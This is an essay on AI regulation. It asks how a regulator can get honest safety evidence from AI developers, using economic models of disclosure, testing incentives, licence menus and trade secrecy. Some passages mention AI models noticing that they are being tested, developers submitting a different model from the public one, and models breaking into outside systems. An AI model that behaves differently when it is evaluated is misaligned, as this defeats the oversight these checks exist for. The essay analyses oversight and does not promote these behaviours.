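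Decisions then get worse because both parties look for less evidence. The party with the burden of proof is less likely to win even with good evidence, so its chance of finding any drops from 86% to 79%. Its opponent can win by discrediting a witness instead of finding contrary evidence, so its chance of finding such evidence drops from 50% to 31%. With redirect, these figures recover to 84% and 41%. The benefit isn't guaranteed. With a different kind of questioning, cross-examination and redirect together led to correct decisions 76.0% of the time, slightly less often than no questioning did.

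A regulator's interview has no opposing lawyer. Fluet and Lanzi find that a neutral decision-maker who asks the questions can learn as much as an arbitrator learns from cross-examination followed by redirect. An official who has already decided that the developer is hiding something is more like an opposing lawyer. For example, the official might ask an engineer, "Did you delete any logs in May?" and stop at "yes", without learning that the system deletes all logs after 90 days. The regulator should let the engineer explain, allow the company's lawyer to ask follow-up questions, and have someone other than the interviewer judge the answers.

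### Running the tests and reading the logs

A regulator that runs its own tests doesn't have to rely on the results the developer chooses to report. A safeguard that fails 40% of the time has only about a 1 in 165 chance of holding in all ten of a regulator's fresh, independent runs, however many successful logs the developer has saved. The regulator also chooses the attacks, the time limit and the definition of failure, so the developer can't present a generous setting as a typical one. Its tests can also expose engineers' mistakes, like the one at Boeing about what MCAS would do after a sensor fault.

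The regulator still needs to know that it has the right model. A developer could supply a version that differs from the one its customers use, as Meta's leaderboard entry differed from the model people could download. Officials can send the same prompts to the supplied model and the public one and compare the results, but they can't do this for a model that only the developer's staff use.

Fresh tests are also poor at finding rare failures. If an attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a test of 100 attempts has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. The developer may already have a record of it from millions of conversations. The model may also detect that it is being tested.

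Tests of a current model can't show what an earlier one did. Even if a repaired safeguard blocks every attack today, the Commission needs logs to find out how many outside systems the developer's models entered last summer. If officials can search the logs themselves, the developer no longer decides how widely to search. But logs contain only what the monitoring captured and the company kept.

Tests and logs cannot show why a developer left something out. A run might be missing because of a decision to mislead, a narrow definition or a clerical error. Staff messages or interviews may reveal the reason, as messages partly did at Boeing.

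### Rules that make unsafe developers stay away

All these checks are meant to discover what the developer knows. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules under which developers would reveal part of what they know by deciding whether to enter the market. To enter, a developer pays a fee and picks a licence from a menu. Each licence caps the developer's earnings, and the cap depends on how the developer's model performs in tests. The regulator designs the menu so that a developer whose model breaks the rules expects to earn no more than the fee, whichever licence it picks, while one whose model complies can expect a profit.

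Suppose the fee is €15 million. A licence lets the developer earn €250 million if its safeguard holds in all six fresh runs, and nothing otherwise. The rules require the safeguard to hold more than 60% of the time. A safeguard that holds exactly 60% of the time passes all six runs 4.7% of the time, so the developer expects to earn €11.7 million, which is less than the fee. At 90%, it passes 53% of the time and the developer expects to earn €133 million before the fee. A developer that knows about 20 failures in 50 runs would therefore stay out, even though the regulator never asked for its list of failures. This licence also deters some developers that comply, because a safeguard that holds 62% of the time wouldn't earn back the fee on average. The regulator would need to offer other licences to keep them in.

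Singh and colleagues prove that a menu can separate the two groups perfectly only if any random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant (the set of non-compliant results must also include its own boundary). Many ordinary rules don't meet this condition. Suppose a safeguard must stop at least 75% of attacks of each of two kinds. One version stops all attacks of the first kind and 60% of the second, while another does the reverse. Both break the rule, but a developer that switches between them at random, using each half the time, stops 80% of each kind and complies without improving either version.

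A regulator could close this loophole by treating all such mixtures as non-compliant, but it would then also fail some developers whose single model stops 80% of each kind of attack. It could instead set a threshold for the average across both kinds, which meets the condition but lets a good score on one make up for a bad score on the other. Checklists, in which a developer fails if it misses any one item, usually have the same problem as the 75% rule.

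The proposal needs only the model's outputs, so a regulator could use it without access to the weights. It assumes that developers know how good their models are and care about expected profit. A company that is overconfident, or that would accept a loss to get ahead of its rivals, might enter anyway. The proposal also screens only for what the tests measure, so a developer with an excellent model could hold a profitable licence and still have an unreported break-in.

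## What do stricter inquiries cost?

A developer that must hand over every result can still avoid a bad one by not running the test. This is the most serious objection to stricter inquiries, because it suggests that demanding more could leave a regulator with less information. Companies can also object that the demands expose their secrets and take up their engineers' time.

### Would developers stop testing?

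Suppose a safeguard is equally likely to work or fail. The regulator gives it 100 points if a test shows that it works, 0 if a test shows that it fails, and 50 if the regulator knows that nobody has tested it. For half of all developers, running the test is as bad as losing 10 points, and for the other half it is as bad as losing 60. The regulator can't tell which group a developer is in.

If developers must disclose every test result, testing earns them either 100 points or 0, for an average of 50. They would get the same 50 without paying for the test, so nobody runs it. If they may withhold results, those with a cheap test run it and disclose only a pass. Of every four developers, one then discloses a pass, one hides a failure and two haven't tested. The regulator gives each of the three that disclose nothing their average, 33 points. A developer with a cheap test can expect 57 points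 after costs if it runs the test and 33 if it doesn't.

| Rule | Cheap test, safeguard works | Cheap test, safeguard fails | Costly test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers may keep results | 100 | 33 | 33 |
| Developers must hand over results | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Same duty, but knowing the result is worth 15 points to the developer | 100 | 0 | 50 |

In the second row, the regulator gets no results under the strict rule. In the third, developers want the results for their own use, perhaps to decide what to repair, so they still run the tests, and the strict rule lets the regulator see everything they find. A strict rule therefore prevents only the tests that a developer would have run because it could hide a failure.

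*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) discusses a 1985 model by Matthews and Postlewaite in which testing is free, so firms test and disclose everything even when no law requires it. In that model, a duty to disclose can't bring out more information, and it may bring out less, because it makes "we didn't test" a believable excuse.

*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) is more favourable to strict rules. It concludes that sellers spend too much on gathering information when disclosure is voluntary, and that a duty to disclose is desirable. The first row of the table shows why they might overspend. The four developers average 50 points, as they would if nobody tested, but two of them have paid for tests that only moved points from one developer to another. The results are worth more to a safety regulator, though,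 because it can act on a failure.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better. A firm that must disclose still gains from testing, because it can set a better price once it knows the risk. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the firm gains half of what the information is worth to society. Under mandatory disclosure, it would then still test, but too little. Letting firms hide results doesn't reliably solve this. *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure* finds that a party without full bargaining power may investigate too little even when it can withhold what it learns.

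Heavier penalties can also reduce disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) studies a seller who owes buyers damages if he is caught hiding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often as the damages or the chance of being caught increases. A likely reason is that buyers will pay more for an asset without an estimate if they might collect damages later. A fine doesn't compensate the regulator like this, so the finding may not apply to AI. But a developer can avoid a fine for hiding a result by never obtaining it.

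### When secret tests help the regulator

*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) describes a case in which the regulator itself is better off if the developer can test in secret. Tests are free in this model, so the developer doesn't avoid them to save money. Both sides want to withdraw unsafe products and keep safe ones, but the regulator requires more confidence that a product is safe.

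A simplified example shows how this works. Of 100 models on the market, 80 are safe and 20 are unsafe, and nobody knows which. The regulator withdraws a model if it is less than 75% sure that the model is safe, while the developer would do so only below 40%. One more test would give these results:

| Result | Safe models | Unsafe models | Confidence that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved safe | 48 | 0 | 100% |
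| Unclear | 32 | 12 | 73% |
| Proved unsafe | 0 | 8 | 0% |

If the regulator sees every result, a developer that tests its model has a 44% chance of getting an unclear result, and the regulator would then withdraw a model the developer wants to keep. The developer has only an 8% chance of learning something that would change its own mind about keeping the model. It therefore doesn't test, and all 20 unsafe models stay on the market.

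If the developer can test in secret, it runs the test, reports the eight models it has proved unsafe, and says nothing about the other 92. Of those 92, 80 are safe, so the regulator is 87% sure that each is safe and leaves them alone. This removes eight unsafe models, and both sides prefer it to no testing.

Secrecy stops helping when the developer and the regulator nearly agree on when to withdraw a model. A developer that would withdraw a model below 70% confidence runs the test even in the open, because it loses little when the regulator withdraws a model with an unclear result. Secrecy would then only let it keep the 12 unsafe models among the unclear ones. In this example, developers start testing in the open once their own threshold is above about 62%.

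Herresthal applies the argument to public registries of drug trials, predicting that they improve decisions when a company's safety standard is close to the regulator's and harm everyone when it is far below. Acting on this would mean giving the most privacy to the companies with the lowest standards, which few regulators could defend in public. The argument also doesn't apply when the regulator would reject a product without further evidence, because the developer then has every reason to test in the open and secrecy gains the regulator nothing. And it requires a developer that cares enough about safety to report proof of danger, since one that would keep selling regardless would hide the eight failures too.

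### Can a regulator require the tests?

In Herresthal's case, the regulator would do even better by requiring the developer to run the test and show the result, although it would then withdraw 32 safe models along with the 20 unsafe ones. The AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to assess the models' risks, so they can't lawfully stop looking for risks altogether.

A duty to test can be hard to enforce. Herresthal notes that drug companies often don't carry out the studies that regulators request after approving a drug, or don't release all the findings. A developer can also comply by running a test that is easy to pass. *Test Design* finds that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass-or-fail certificates are likely to dominate, and that a planner could do better by raising the standard for a pass. Polinsky and Shavell leave duties to test out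 of their model because a regulator may not know what a test costs the firm. In the first example, a general duty would force half of developers to spend 60 points on a test that might not be worth it.

A regulator can encourage tests without requiring them by marking untested safeguards down. In that example, lowering the mark from 50 to 35 is enough, because a developer with a cheap test expects to get 40 points, after costs, from running it. The regulator would have to announce this policy in advance and stick to it, even though it knows that untested safeguards deserve 50 on average. Hart, Kremer and Perry found that a reader gains nothing from such promises, but they assumed that the evidence already exists, whereas here the promise leads developers to produce it. The policy penalizes developers for whom the test really is too expensive.

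Making companies pay for harm has a similar effect. Polinsky and Shavell find that if a firm must compensate customers in full whether or not it was careless, it has a reason to test under either disclosure rule, because it wants to know what it will owe. This argument is least convincing for catastrophic risks, since a bankrupt company can't pay.

None of these remedies protects tests that nobody has thought to require. An engineer who tries a strange attack out of curiosity may find the most important failure of the year, but a cautious lawyer could discourage that experiment without breaking any rule. The regulator can reduce this risk by asking for a repair when a developer finds and promptly reports a failure, and reserving fines for failures that developers hide.

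### What lax inquiries cost

Letting developers choose what to disclose also affects what they build. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) models a firm that picks a project in private and cares what an observer believes about the outcome before it is public. The firm may obtain early evidence of the outcome, which it can show or hide.

In their example, one project is certain to yield 4, and another yields 0 or 6 with equal probability, for an average of 3. The projects could be an established safeguard and an experimental one. If the observer expects the firm to choose the first, it takes silence to mean 4. A firm that secretly picks the second can show a 6 and hide a 0. If it has a 50% chance of obtaining evidence, it can expect a rating of 4.5, so it picks the second. The observer anticipates this and rates silence lower. The firm ends up with an average of 3 instead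 of 4, and would be better off without control over disclosure.

The loss can be larger. If the firm has a one in ten chance of obtaining evidence, it would prefer a one in ten chance of 10, worth 1 on average, to a guaranteed 1.8. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that a firm with some chance of obtaining evidence can lose up to half of the achievable value. If half of its payoff depends on the real outcome instead of the observer's opinion, it can lose at most 15%.

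This distortion is a reason for strict inquiries. It disappears if the firm cannot control what the observer sees, or if everyone knows that the firm has the evidence, because unravelling then forces it to disclose. For a firm that cares only about the observer's opinion, raising the chance that it has evidence from 50% to 90% cuts the greatest possible loss from 33% to 9%. Requiring firms to test therefore improves their choice of project as well as the observer's information.

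If only a company's critics can disclose evidence, the opposite problem arises. The company becomes too cautious, and the loss can be almost total. A developer whose regulator heard only from whistleblowers and rivals might keep an old safeguard that never embarrasses it, even if a new one would work better on average. In the model, the two distortions cancel out when the company and its critics are equally likely to have evidence.

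### Which secrets are worth keeping?

Companies often have good reasons for secrecy, but they can give the same reasons to hide embarrassing facts. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that regulators shouldn't take these reasons at face value. They write mainly about systems that make decisions about people, such as loan applicants, and treat whoever runs the system as the public's agent, who may use secrecy to serve their own interests.

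They accept a trade-secret claim only if disclosure would let competitors copy what a company had invested in before it earned the investment back. A patent, a government contract or being first to market may already protect the investment. They apply a similar test to the fear that people will "game" a system. Disclosure makes gaming a serious threat only if the system is an imperfect measure of what it is meant to assess, and people can fairly easily change what it measures without becoming more deserving.

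If we replace loan applicants with attackers, a rough test for AI safeguards is whether disclosing a piece of information would help someone get past them. An attacker who knows which phrases a filter looks for can easily avoid them, so a developer has a sound reason not to publish those phrases. Knowing that the filter failed in 20 out of 50 runs doesn't help anyone get past it, although it might help attackers choose which company to try first.

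| What the regulator wants | Reason not to publish it | Reason to keep it from the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs and failures | Weak, mostly embarrassment | None |
| Prompts that got past the safeguard | Strong, because attackers could copy them | Weak, if the regulator can store them safely |
| Methods that speed up AI research | Strong, because rivals could copy them | Moderate, because a leak can't be undone |
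| Names of staff who objected to a release | Strong, to protect them | Moderate, if the regulator can question them without a list |

Cofone and Strandburg's scepticism is less persuasive for the third row. They count competitors' ability to build on an invention as a benefit of disclosure. But if the invention speeds up the development of dangerous models, its spread may harm the public as well as the company. Anthropic gave competitors' speed as its reason for redacting METR's report, and that reason can be sincere even if it also serves the company's interests.

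A regulator can require partial disclosure, which falls between full publication and secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg recommend disclosing different things to different audiences, in stages. Error rates come first because they reveal little that competitors or cheats can use. If the errors show a suspicious pattern, the company has to explain it or disclose more. An AI regulator could likewise start with the counts of runs and failures, and ask for sensitive logs only where the counts need explaining.

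For the most sensitive material, officials could read documents on the developer's premises without taking copies, or send an independent reviewer. Reading on the premises lowers the risk of a leak but makes it harder to compare companies. If only the regulator sees the material, outsiders can't check whether officials understood it. Publishing it a year or two later, when competitors have less use for it, would let outsiders check.

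### Staff time and frank conversation

If 30 developers each answer ten questions and an official spends two days on each answer, a first reading takes 600 working days. That is nearly a year's work for three people, which the AI Office can manage. The work for developers depends largely on when they record the details of their runs. Software can record the date, settings and outcome of each run as it happens, but engineers may need weeks to reconstruct them a year later. A regulator can therefore save developers a lot of work by announcing in advance which records it will ask for.

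Fixed costs burden small developers most. Spending €200,000 on a reply would take 0.002% of annual revenue from a company earning €10 billion a year, but 10% from one earning €2 million. *Regulating Product Communication* reports a 2005 finding by Bushee and Leuz that disclosure rules for US shares traded outside the main exchanges raised costs so much that smaller firms left the market. The Commission already limits this problem by sending its additional questions only to developers whose models pose systemic risk. A small company with a dangerous model should still have to answer them, because the harm the model could do doesn't depend on the company's revenue.

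Formal demands may also end useful conversations. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, describes supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative" and writes that the first request was less simple than its title suggested. An engineer might once have phoned an official about an odd test result the day it appeared. If the company can be fined for a careless or incomplete answer, its lawyers will want to understand the result first, and the official may receive a brief, guarded account a month later.

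How much information the regulator loses depends on how much companies volunteered before. The Commission evidently wasn't getting everything it needed from OpenAI and Anthropic informally. It could preserve some voluntary disclosure by letting developers report early findings without risking a fine for honest mistakes, provided they send a full written account within, say, 30 days. The protection should cover only what a developer reports before anyone asks. Otherwise, companies would label awkward answers "preliminary" to avoid fines.
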